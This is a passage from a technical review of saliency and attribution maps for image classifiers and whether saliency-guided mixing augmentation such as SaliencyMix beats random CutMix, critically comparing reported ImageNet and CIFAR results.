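For a linear model, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the values are 1.8 and 0.2 in both codings. With a baseline of zeros, they change to −0.2 and −0.8 in the second coding, because zero means black in the first coding and white in the second. Kindermans and colleagues found the same result with a network trained on handwritten digits. SmoothGrad was as stable as the method whose maps it averaged. The black baseline also failed when they added a checkered pattern to the images instead of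 the same number to every pixel, and the pattern then appeared in the maps.

Much ImageNet software shifts its inputs by subtracting the dataset's average colour from every picture. Zero then stands for that average, so gradient times input gives no attribution to a pixel of exactly that colour. Changing which colour zero stands for can move the map's peak to another object. A training method can easily avoid this by using the plain gradient, or by defining its baseline as a colour and converting it to whatever coding the network uses.

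### Adding a little noise

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed 512 ImageNet pictures too slightly for a person to notice, without changing the predicted class. They used three kinds of map: the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image.

In their mildest test, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, compared with about 2% expected by chance. But the overall shape of the maps changed little, so much of the movement was probably local. If the peak moves from the ox's ear to its horn, a patch 100 pixels wide still shows the ox. The researchers did not report how often the peak left the object.

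Deliberate changes distorted the maps more. A program altered the image in 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most, without changing any pixel value by more than 8 in total. One version lowered the scores of the top pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck. A patch cut around that focus would show sky labelled "trailer truck". Ordinary noise is very unlikely to do this, so the attack matters mainly when someone who wants to spoil the training can alter the images.

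A small model shows how a tiny change can move the peak. Suppose a classifier uses both the ox and the grass as evidence for "ox":

S = 3 · ReLU(ox) + 4 · ReLU(grass − 0.5)

| Value of ox | Value of grass | Score | Gradient for ox | Gradient for grass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.49 | 3.00 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 3.04 | 3 | 4 |

The change switches on a ReLU, which moves the gradient's peak from the ox to the grass but raises the score by only about 1%. After the change, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero still peaks on the ox, giving it 3 and the grass 0.04. This fits the experiments, in which integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

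Moving a saliency map's peak takes at least two parts of the network that respond to different regions. Ghorbani and colleagues also analyse a simpler model, S = g(w · x), where g is a smooth curve. A small change to the input x can alter this model's gradients a lot, but it multiplies all of them by the same factor, so the peak doesn't move.

They also point out that the map may be correct both before and after the change, because the network's sensitivity differs between the two pictures. But the ox hasn't moved, so at least one of the two peaks in the example is useless for finding it.

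### Changing the class

An attribution map's main advantage over a visual saliency detector is that it depends on the label. *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested this dependence by computing maps of the same picture for a network's two most probable classes, then measuring how many of the top 5% of pixels the two maps shared. The table shows where the median overlap on ImageNet was significantly below 50%. That threshold is lenient, because chance alone would give an overlap of 5%.

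| Map | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ablation-CAM | No | Yes | No | No |
| LayerCAM | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score-CAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CASE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Williamson and colleagues designed CASE for this purpose. The other methods are Grad-CAM and its relatives, and four of those five failed on ResNet.

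This result is weaker evidence against saliency-guided training than it appears, because a network's two most probable classes are often close relatives, such as "ox" and "water buffalo". If the picture shows one animal, both maps should highlight it, so a large overlap is correct. A large overlap would be a problem in a photograph of an ox beside a barn, but the test doesn't separate the two cases.

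Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, instead compared the maps for the most and least probable classes, using VGG16 and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The correlation was close to 1 for guided backpropagation and negative for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM's maps do change when the classes are very different. This is encouraging, because a training method mostly needs the map to distinguish an ox from a barn, not an ox from a buffalo. But the least probable class is almost never in the picture, so the comparison doesn't test the barn photograph either. The difficult part of VOC, on which Grad-CAM beat guided backpropagation by 21 points, is a closer test.

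CASE makes the map more specific by removing evidence that similar classes share. It takes the gradient γ_u for the chosen class and the average gradient γ̄ for the three classes that the network most often confuses with it, and subtracts the part they have in common:

γ⊥ = γ_u − ( ⟨γ_u, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖² ) · γ̄

Suppose one feature map responds to horns and has a value of 2 at the ox's head, and another responds to hide and has a value of 8 at its flank. If the weights for "ox" are 3 and 1, the head scores 6 and the flank 8. If the average weights for the similar classes are 1 and 1, the formula subtracts 2 from each "ox" weight, leaving 1 and −1. The head now scores 2 and the flank −8, so the peak moves from the flank to the head but stays on the ox.

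The outcome could be worse if the training photographs show oxen on grass and buffalo in water. The animals might then be the evidence the two classes share, and removing that evidence could leave the map's peak on the grass. Williamson and colleagues measured how far the network's confidence fell when they removed the highlighted pixels, not whether those pixels lay on the object. By that measure, CASE matched or beat the other methods on three networks but did worse than three of them on VGG.

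### Changing the layer

Rebuffi and colleagues also used the pointing game to measure how much worse Grad-CAM locates objects at earlier layers. On VOC with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM reached 90.3% at its best layer, but at most layers it scored below the centre baseline of 69.6%.

They attribute this to the way Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole feature map. Suppose a feature map from an early layer responds to edges and has a value of 5 on both the ox and the barn. A stronger response on the ox would raise the "ox" score, with a gradient of 1, and a stronger response on the barn would lower it, with a gradient of −1. The average is 0, so Grad-CAM gives this feature map no weight. Multiplying each value by its own gradient gives 5 on the ox and −5 on the barn. Rebuffi and colleagues call this linear approximation, and it is the same calculation as HiResCAM apart from the final ReLU. In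 late layers, the feature maps themselves tend to distinguish between classes, so averaging does less harm.

The layer also matters for the plain gradient. In the 2019 tests by Fong and colleagues with a ResNet-50, the gradient's pointing-game score on VOC was 72.3% at the input and 83.9% at the best single layer. Changing the layer therefore moved the peak onto the object in at least 11.6% of cases. But finding the best layer by this score requires annotated object positions.

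Another option is to combine the layers. Rebuffi and colleagues tried weighted sums and weighted products of the maps, such as

M = √(m₁ · m₂)

for two layers with equal weights. Suppose a coarse late map gives the ox's eye 0.9 and the edge of the barn 0.1, while a detailed early map gives them 0.8 and 1. The early map alone peaks on the barn, but the combined values are 0.85 for the eye and 0.32 for the barn. The peak is back on the ox, and it is more precise than in the coarse map.

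The gains in practice were small. The best combination of layers raised linear approximation's score from 90.2% to 91.2% with ResNet-50, and from 74.5% to 77.4% with VGG16 on the difficult pictures. Combining layers lowered Grad-CAM's score with VGG16 on all pictures from 86.6% to 80.6%, probably because Grad-CAM gives poor maps at most VGG16 layers.

Even two layers near the end of a network can give different results. In tests by Williamson and colleagues, all the methods distinguished between the top two classes at DenseNet-201's last convolution, but only Score-CAM and CASE did so at the normalisation layer just before the classifier. The researchers suggest that the convolution works better because few of its channels are active for any one class, fewer than 20 on average. But that convolution has only 32 channels, and the classifier uses 1,920, most of which come from earlier layers.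 A map from the last convolution may therefore be more specific to the class while leaving out most of what the classifier uses.

### Changing the method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of them had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, participants either settled such disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

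Krishna and colleagues also measured how much the methods disagree on an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet. The rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 across all pixels, while the correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole regions, was 0.90. This gap has at least two causes. LIME and KernelSHAP are similar methods, and their regions came from VOC's object outlines, which divide a picture into far fewer pieces than it has pixels and so leave less room for disagreement.

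Pointing-game scores put bounds on how often two methods' peaks can lie on the same object, which a pixel correlation of 0.001 doesn't reveal. On ViT-B/16, LRP-γ had a hit rate of 87.3% and the input gradient 36.1%, so in at least 51.2% of the pictures one peak was on the object and the other was not. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations scored 86.6% and 88.0% on VOC with VGG16, so both must have hit the object in at least 74.6% of cases. Swapping Grad-CAM for extremal perturbations would change the patches much less than swapping LRP-γ for the input gradient.

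Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these disagreements are to be expected because the methods compute different quantities. Krishna and colleagues' results on tables of personal data fit this view. The gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient measures how quickly the score changes as a feature changes, while gradient times input estimates how much the feature contributes to the score. In the two-pixel example with black stored as −1, the gradients are 2 and 1 and the products are −0.2 and −0.8, so the maps peak in magnitude at different pixels without contradicting each other.

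Before calling two methods inconsistent, Sarpong and Commey would check that both explain the same output, use the same features, and treat missing features and baselines the same way. They would also measure how much of the difference comes from approximation error.

These checks may explain why two maps peak on different objects, but determining which map locates the ox better requires images with annotated positions.

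### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on what one can infer from methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP, the family that includes KernelSHAP. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions are complete, so they add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline.
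- They are linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The feature can vary around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the small range of interest.
- The model could be any function that behaves in a chosen way within that range and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

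Now suppose someone uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours within that range, for example whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the same for the second. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

which is no better than tossing a coin.

With a single feature, it is easy to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

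f(x) = x

h(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly above 1 raises f and lowers h.

The theorem covers the worst case among all the allowed models, and attribution might work better on real networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of random curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong with a probability between 25% and 50%. In experiments with image classifiers, integrated gradients and SHAP predicted the effect of changing a single pixel little better than guessing, as did the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover. The gradient must succeed for small enough changes, because it measures exactly their effect, but the experiments used changes of up to 10% of a pixel's range.

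The theorem compares different models under one method, so it doesn't prove that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of this. It also doesn't establish whether the saliency peak tends to lie on the ox. It does mean that small changes to the pixel with the highest integrated gradient could have no effect on the score. A high value on the ox therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier is sensitive to that spot, although the spot could still be a good place to cut a patch.

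A later paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The computer-checked proof relies on there being equally good models that use the features differently. If one model relies more on horns and another more on grass, a faithful ranking has to differ between them, so it can't be stable. Neighbouring pixels are also strongly correlated, but swapping two pixels from the same horn in the ranking hardly moves the patch. A swap does harm when one of the correlated features is the object and the other is its background.

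### Changing the weights by further training

Random weights are an extreme case. A method that takes its maps from the model being trained faces a gentler change, as training updates the weights. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how this affects the maps of three networks that classify chest X-rays. They compared each network's maps after 8 and 19 epochs, using only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times. The overlap in the table is the IoU of the regions above 20% of each map's maximum. The shift is how far the map's centre of mass moved, converted here from a share of the diagonal to pixels in a 224-pixel image.

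| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Shift, LayerCAM | Shift, Grad-CAM++ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 29 pixels | 43 pixels |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 30 pixels | 32 pixels |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 32 pixels | 44 pixels |

InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and method, so a network's explanations can't be called stable without naming the method. Only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, so their description of the result as a complete reversal is too strong. The study covers only two closely related methods and one set of X-rays, but it shows that a stability result for one combination may not carry over to another.

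For cut-and-paste training, shifts in the centre of mass are more relevant than the overlaps. The largest average shift is 44 pixels, and a SaliencyMix patch covering 20% of the image normally extends 50 pixels from the peak in each direction. If the peak moved as far as the centre of mass, the new patch would usually still include the old peak. But the peak can move much farther. If a map has two nearly equal bright spots, one on each lung, a slight change in their strengths can move the peak from one lung to the other while the centre of mass barely moves.

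## Whether saliency guidance improves trained models

If the saliency peak shifts or misses the object, this matters to a training method only if it changes the trained model's accuracy. The natural comparison for SaliencyMix is CutMix, which pastes rectangles the same way but picks them at random.

### SaliencyMix against CutMix

Uddin and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-100, with and without the standard augmentation of padding, random cropping and flipping. The table shows the average test error over five runs. WideResNet-28-10 is a 28-layer network with ten times the usual number of channels.

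| Network | Standard augmentation | CutMix | SaliencyMix | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | No | 34.42% | 28.73% | 5.69 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 31.65% | 24.89% | 6.76 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | No | 23.21% | 19.45% | 3.76 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 19.42% | 19.29% | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 18.72% | 18.57% | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Yes | 16.66% | 16.56% | 0.10 |

The gain is large without standard augmentation and nearly disappears with it. Hardly anyone trains an image classifier without flips and crops, so the last three rows matter more in practice.

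Gains that small are hard to tell from chance. With standard augmentation, the ResNet-18 errors varied between runs by about 0.21 points for SaliencyMix and 0.23 for CutMix. If those are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.21² + 0.23²) / 5) = 0.14

which is as large as the gain itself. But SaliencyMix also beat CutMix by 0.11 to 0.15 points with all three networks on CIFAR-10, where the runs varied less. Six small gains in the same direction suggest a real but slight advantage.

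On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's error fell from 21.40% with CutMix to 21.26% with saliency guidance, a difference of 70 photographs out of 50,000. A ResNet-101's error fell from 20.17% to 20.09%, or 40 photographs. These are best results, not averages. Yun and colleagues had already published the CutMix figure for ResNet-50, so the two ResNet-50 figures probably come from different teams' training runs. The gain was larger on ImageNet pictures altered to fool the network, where accuracy rose from 31.0% to 32.96%.

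Uddin and colleagues don't explain why standard augmentation makes such a difference, but patch size may be one reason. CutMix trims any patch that crosses the edge of the image. If a patch is a fraction a of the image's width and its centre is chosen at random, an average of a − a²/4 of the image's width remains after trimming, and the same holds for the height. Averaged over all values of r, trimming reduces the patch from 50% of the image to 32%. A patch centred near the middle loses little or nothing, so SaliencyMix probably mixes its pictures more heavily than CutMix does. Heavier mixing would help most when nothing else prevents overfitting. If so, part of the 5.69-point gain comes from heavier mixing rather than from finding the object.

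### Four detectors and five ways to paste

In the SaliencyMix paper, Uddin and colleagues also compared four saliency detectors: Montabone and Soto's, the spectral residual, frequency-tuned saliency and BASNet. They tested each by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-pixel images. Montabone and Soto's detector gave the lowest error on both datasets.

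This doesn't show that it finds objects best, because nobody counted how often each detector's peak hit the labelled object. BASNet was also at a disadvantage on CIFAR-10, because the program had to enlarge each picture sevenfold to BASNet's 224-pixel input size and then shrink the map. The paper mentions no separate validation images for CIFAR-10, so the choice of detector may have relied on the same test images as the final comparison. Picking the best of several options that way can easily produce an apparent gain of a tenth of a point.

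The second experiment compared five schemes for cutting and pasting patches. The two that took the patch from around the source image's least salient pixel had clearly higher error on both datasets than the three that took it from around the most salient pixel. This is good evidence that the patch's content matters.

However, a patch around the least salient pixel is close to the worst choice. Random CutMix patches usually contain some of the source object, but none of the five schemes used random patches. The experiment therefore measures how much it hurts to choose patches that avoid the object, but it doesn't test whether choosing salient patches is better than choosing at random.

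### Adding the random patch

In *ResizeMix*, Qin, Fang and colleagues (2020) compared salient and non-salient regions. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 and used Grad-CAM to find the regions.

| Source patch | Where it goes in the target | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 81.20% |
| Random | Same coordinates (CutMix) | 83.40% |
| Random | Non-salient region | 83.93% |
| Random | Salient region | 83.97% |
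| Non-salient | Random place | 83.93% |
| Salient | Random place | 84.07% |
| Random | Random place | 84.14% |
| Whole image, shrunk | Random place | 84.31% |

With random pasting, the best and worst ways of cutting the patch differ by 0.21 points, or 21 of the 10,000 test images. Salient patches led to 14 more correct classifications than non-salient ones and 7 fewer than random ones. Qin and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between runs, but results for the same type of network varied by about 0.2 points in the SaliencyMix experiments. The differences therefore suggest that the choice of patch mattered little here, and they don't prove that random patches are better than salient ones.

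Where the patch was pasted mattered more than whether it was salient. Pasting a random patch at a random place, instead of at its original coordinates, raised accuracy by 0.74 points without using a saliency map. Qin and colleagues attribute this to variety, since the same patch can appear anywhere in the target. They give the same explanation for why random patches did slightly better than salient ones, but the difference was seven images, which is too small to need explaining.

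Their own method, ResizeMix, is the last row. It shrinks the entire source image and pastes it at a random place in the target:

τ drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 0.8

patch width = τ · image width

source label weight = τ²

With τ = 0.5 and 224-pixel images, the patch is 112 pixels wide and the source label gets 25%. If the source shows a cat, the patch contains the whole cat, so the method can't paste only background and label it "cat". It needs no saliency map and almost no extra computation. The patch can still cover the target's object, and a cat that was small in the source becomes tiny in the mixture. On a 32-pixel CIFAR image with τ = 0.1, the entire source shrinks to about 3 pixels across, though its label weight is only 1%.

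The lead of ResizeMix over random cutting and pasting, 0.17 points, depends on the range of τ. Qin and colleagues tried four ranges:

| Range of τ | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1–0.9 | 83.91% |
| 0.1–0.8 | 84.31% |
| 0.1–0.7 | 83.72% |
| 0.2–0.8 | 83.70% |

With three of the four, ResizeMix did worse than random cutting and pasting.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments put salient patches ahead of non-salient ones. They disagree about how much it matters, and there are several possible reasons:

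- **The map.** Montabone and Soto's detector uses brightness contrast. Qin and colleagues attached Grad-CAM to the network, so if they used the network in training, its early maps came from a model that had learned little.
- **The meaning of "non-salient".** Uddin and colleagues used the single least salient pixel. In a Grad-CAM map many pixels tie for the lowest value, and Qin and colleagues picked one of them at random, so their non-salient patches varied more and may often have included part of the object.
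- **The pasting rule.** In the SaliencyMix experiment, the map also determined where each non-salient patch went. Random pasting may have made up for some of the harm from bad patches.
- **The data and the network.** One experiment used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet with ResNets, the other CIFAR-100 with a wider network.
- **Standard augmentation.** The main SaliencyMix results show how much this can change a gap, but the paper doesn't specify whether its comparison of the five schemes used it.
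- **Chance.** The SaliencyMix figures average three or five runs. The number of runs behind the ResizeMix figures is unknown.

An experiment to separate these causes would keep the network, dataset, training schedule and distribution of patch sizes fixed, and change the detector, the pasting rule or the standard augmentation one at a time.

It would also need two controls that neither paper has. The first would give each image the saliency map of a different image, so that the patches were still concentrated in the middle of the picture but had no connection to the object in it. If accuracy stayed the same, the detector would be contributing only a general idea of where objects tend to be. The second would pick one random point per image and reuse it in every epoch. Comparing this with fresh random points would measure the effect of varying the point. The saliency peak is also a single reused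 point, so comparing the two would measure the effect of using saliency to choose it.

Such an experiment takes many runs. Each method needs roughly 16 · (s/d)² runs to detect a true difference d in four cases out of five, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For s = 0.2 and d = 0.1, that is 64 runs per method. Uddin and colleagues took about 0.9 hours to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so comparing two methods would take about 115 hours on their machine. This is practical for CIFAR but not for most ImageNet experiments, so differences of tenths of a point on ImageNet are weak evidence that one method is better.

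### Changing the learning rate schedule

A small advantage can also depend on how the rest of the training works. The learning rate sets how far the algorithm moves the weights in each step. A common schedule keeps it constant for many epochs and then cuts it sharply a few times. Luu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Expeditious Saliency-guided Mix-up through Random Gradient Thresholding*, instead tried a one-cycle schedule, which raises the rate during the first 30% of training and then lowers it to almost nothing. These are their results for an 18-layer network trained for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100:

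| Method | Step schedule | One-cycle schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CutMix | 78.71% | 80.60% |
| Puzzle Mix | 79.38% | 79.75% |
| Co-Mixup | 80.13% | 79.79% |

CutMix moves from last place to first. The two saliency-guided methods, when trained for 1,200 epochs, reached 80.48% and 80.47% at best, still slightly behind CutMix.

Luu and colleagues favoured CutMix by applying the settings from their CutMix experiment to the other two methods, which might have gained more from settings of their own. For three further networks, they compare CutMix under the new schedule with the guided methods under the old one, so those results don't isolate the effect of saliency. Even then, Puzzle Mix stayed just ahead of CutMix on WideResNet-28-10, at 84.05% to 83.97%. The experiment does show that changing the schedule can raise accuracy by more than the whole gain reported for using a saliency map.

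The same paper contains some of the best evidence in favour of saliency. Its method, R-Mix, uses the loss gradient to divide each image into more and less salient parts at a random threshold. Where only one image is salient, the mixture shows that image, and elsewhere it blends the two. When both methods used the one-cycle schedule, R-Mix beat CutMix by 0.5 to 1.0 points on all four networks, averaged over ten runs. The saliency map isn't the only difference between them, though, because R-Mix also blends pixels as mixup does.

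Luu and colleagues then reversed the rule, so that the mixture showed the less salient image wherever the two differed. Accuracy on the 18-layer network fell from 81.49% to 75.42%, below the 76.41% they list for training without mixing. The map therefore contains information that matters a great deal to training, but this experiment again compares saliency guidance with the worst choice. When they simply cut and pasted the most salient regions, much as SaliencyMix does, the network reached 79.88%, less than the 80.60% it reached with random CutMix.

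### Sixteen methods in the same code

*OpenMixup* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put 16 mixing methods into one code base and trained each three times. Members of the team also developed AutoMix and SAMix, which learn how to mix pictures and come first in most of the tables. Their involvement is a reason for caution about the results for those two methods, but not about the comparison between CutMix and SaliencyMix.

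The next table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after 100 epochs on ImageNet. The computation figures are from Luu and colleagues, with ordinary training as 1. They don't list ResizeMix, which needs no extra pass through the network.

| Method | Luu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cost per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No mixing | 75.97% | 76.83% | 1 |
| CutMix | 77.08% | 77.17% | 1 |
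| SaliencyMix | 77.14% | 77.14% | 2 |
| ResizeMix | – | 77.42% | – |
| R-Mix | 77.41% | – | 2 |
| Puzzle Mix | 77.51% | 77.54% | 2.9 |
| Co-Mixup | 77.61% | – | 3 |
| AutoMix | 77.91% | 77.91% | 2 |

SaliencyMix leads CutMix by 0.06 points in the first column and trails by 0.03 in the second. The first comparison is probably unfair. The figures for SaliencyMix and AutoMix are identical in both columns, which suggests a shared source, and Luu and colleagues say their longer list includes methods with different training set-ups.

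Li and colleagues also tested other ResNets and longer training, giving nine ImageNet comparisons. SaliencyMix beat CutMix in two and was 0.1 points worse on average. ResizeMix beat CutMix in eight, by an average of 0.3 points, and Puzzle Mix beat CutMix in all nine, by an average of 0.5. So on these networks, using a full saliency map of both images and searching for the best arrangement gives a consistent gain, but using a single saliency peak does not.

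Saliency guidance should help most when the object is small, because random patches then miss it more often. The iNaturalist collections are a good test, since many of their photographs show a plant or animal against a large background. In four comparisons on these collections, SaliencyMix was better than CutMix three times, with differences from −0.39 to +0.36 points. Puzzle Mix was better than CutMix all four times, by 0.13 to 0.45 points. These results mostly favour saliency guidance, but the gains are no larger than on ImageNet.

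### What the extra computation could buy

Estimates of how much computation SaliencyMix adds to training differ widely. Luu and colleagues estimate that it requires twice as much as ordinary training, and Qin and colleagues estimate 280 extra GPU-hours for ImageNet. But Uddin and colleagues measured 0.91 hours for a CIFAR-10 run, compared with 0.89 for CutMix, and Li and colleagues found no difference in training time. The lower figures are more plausible, because SaliencyMix's saliency detector doesn't use the network being trained. A factor of two fits methods that need a gradient map, such as R-Mix, which took 0.77 seconds per ImageNet batch, compared with 0.40 for ordinary training.

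How much Puzzle Mix slows training depends on the network. In CIFAR-100 experiments by Li and colleagues, it lengthened training from 27 to 35 hours with a small vision transformer, but from 10 to 53 hours with ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network.

Each epoch of Puzzle Mix takes 2.9 times as much computation as one of CutMix, so 100 epochs of Puzzle Mix should be compared with about 290 of CutMix. In the OpenMixup tests with a ResNet-50, Puzzle Mix reached 77.54% after 100 epochs and CutMix reached 78.69% after 300. For a fixed amount of computation, training longer with random patches would therefore have worked better. When both methods train for 300 epochs, Puzzle Mix leads CutMix by only 0.17 points, and ResizeMix is slightly ahead of Puzzle Mix.

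The ResizeMix paper has the opposite problem. It compares ResizeMix after 300 epochs (79.00%) with a Puzzle Mix result (77.51%) that matches the 100-epoch figure in the table above. Most of the 1.49-point lead probably comes from longer training.

### Vision transformers

The advantage of Puzzle Mix mostly disappears on vision transformers. Li and colleagues trained six of them on ImageNet for 300 epochs.

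| Network | CutMix | SaliencyMix | Attentive CutMix | ResizeMix | Puzzle Mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-T | 74.23% | 74.17% | 74.07% | 74.79% | 73.85% |
| DeiT-S | 80.13% | 79.88% | 80.32% | 78.61% | 80.45% |
| DeiT-B | 81.61% | 80.72% | 82.42% | 80.89% | 81.63% |
| PVT-T | 75.53% | 75.71% | 74.98% | 76.05% | 75.48% |
| PVT-S | 79.64% | 79.69% | 79.84% | 79.55% | 79.70% |
| Swin-T | 81.23% | 81.37% | 81.29% | 81.36% | 81.47% |
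| Average | 78.73% | 78.59% | 78.82% | 78.54% | 78.76% |

The five averages lie within 0.3 points of each other, and no method is consistently best. One reason may be that the training recipe already includes several strong augmentations. Most of SaliencyMix's gain on CIFAR-100 also vanished once the training included other augmentation.

The Puzzle Mix column comes from the paper's appendix. For DeiT-S and Swin-T, the main text swaps these figures with those of another method, FMix, which would put Puzzle Mix at only 77.37% on DeiT-S. The appendix is more likely to be right because Puzzle Mix also beat FMix by 6.7 points when the same network was trained on CIFAR-100 for 600 epochs.

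On CIFAR-100, the differences between methods are much larger. After 200 epochs, DeiT-S reached 74.12% with CutMix, 69.78% with SaliencyMix and 68.45% with ResizeMix. But the methods drew their patch sizes from different distributions. CutMix favoured patches covering about half of the picture, while SaliencyMix favoured patches covering almost none or almost all of it, which leave one of the two images almost intact. The 4.3-point gap between CutMix and SaliencyMix therefore can't be attributed to saliency alone.

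### The gains reported in 2026

Islam and colleagues report larger improvements for S²-FracMix, which blends altered patches back into the image they came from. A ResNet-18 trained with it reached 82.74% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 79.12% for SaliencyMix and 78.17% for CutMix. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 78.54%, compared with 77.14% for SaliencyMix and 77.17% for CutMix.

The CIFAR-100 comparison mixes training lengths. The figures for the older methods match the 800-epoch results in OpenMixup, while S²-FracMix trained for 200 epochs. CutMix did better with 200 epochs, at 79.45%, which reduces S²-FracMix's lead over it from 4.6 to 3.3 points.

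Much of the remaining gain comes from combining methods. For each picture, the program picks at random between its own procedure, mixup, CutMix and ResizeMix. With only its own procedure, the ResNet-18 reached 81.73%, compared with 81.02% for RandomMix, which alternates between four older mixing methods. With ResNeXt-50, another convolutional network, the procedure and RandomMix were practically equal, at 82.22% and 82.21%, and a third combination scored 82.56%. The paper nevertheless concludes that its core procedure beats both of the other combinations.

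The saliency map's contribution is harder to determine. Mixing an image with its own salient patches, without fractals, gave 79.54%, 1.5 points above no mixing. The next row of that table, labelled "FracMix", gives 81.73%. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same figure for the core procedure with saliency included, so the row doesn't show the effect of the fractals separately from that of the map.

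In a more informative test, on photographs of cars, Islam and colleagues reached 92.78% accuracy by rotating the salient pixels in a patch and blurring the rest, 91.87% by applying an equal mixture of rotation and blur to the whole patch, and 85.52% with the baseline. Using the map to choose which pixels to rotate and which to blur therefore accounts for 0.9 of the 7.3 points gained, although both versions used the map to choose which patches to accept. Islam and colleagues also say, without giving figures, that moderate errors by the detector have little effect on accuracy. If so, precise localisation can't be the main source of the improvement.

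Islam and colleagues report that InstructMixup, in which a generative model edits the patches, scores exactly 0.20 or 0.30 points higher than S²-FracMix in each of ten comparisons across three datasets. That is surprisingly regular for results that vary by up to 0.10 points between runs, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Even if the gain holds up, it wouldn't come from a better saliency map, because both methods use the same detector.

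### Label accuracy against variety

Choosing patches by saliency makes the labels more accurate but reduces the number of different patches. On a 32-pixel CIFAR image, a patch with r = 0.2 is about 14 pixels wide and fits in 19 × 19 = 361 positions. Choosing the patch by the saliency peak leaves only one of these. Standard crops don't restore much variety. They shift the whole picture, and the patch usually moves with the peak, so it still shows the same part of the object.

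The experiments suggest that accuracy depends unevenly on how often the patch contains the object. Choosing patches away from the object can greatly reduce accuracy, as happened with the reversed version of R-Mix. Random patches already contain part of the object most of the time, and using salient patches instead changes accuracy little.

Locating the object more accurately also doesn't change how the label is calculated. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists nine ways of mixing images separately from eight ways of setting the mixed label. SaliencyMix changes how CutMix mixes images but keeps its label rule.

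ResizeMix avoids part of the trade-off by keeping the entire source object while varying its size and position, but shrinking the object loses detail. Qin and colleagues compared shrinking with cropping by training networks on half-size pictures. On CIFAR-100, whole pictures shrunk to half size gave 71.90% accuracy, while random crops of that size gave 66.70% when the test used central crops. That favours shrinking, but a network trained without close-ups may learn less about an object's parts. On Tiny-ImageNet, Li and colleagues found ResizeMix 1.8 points worse than CutMix with a ResNet-18 and 0.6 points worse with a ResNeXt-50, so keeping the whole object isn't always better.

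If a lack of variety were SaliencyMix's main weakness, it should suffer more than CutMix in long training, when the same patches return again and again. The CIFAR-100 results from Li and colleagues allow a rough check:

| Network | Method | 200 epochs | 1,200 epochs | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | CutMix | 79.45% | 78.29% | −1.16 |
| ResNet-18 | SaliencyMix | 79.75% | 77.66% | −2.09 |
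| ResNeXt-50 | CutMix | 81.52% | 77.17% | −4.35 |
| ResNeXt-50 | SaliencyMix | 80.72% | 77.51% | −3.21 |

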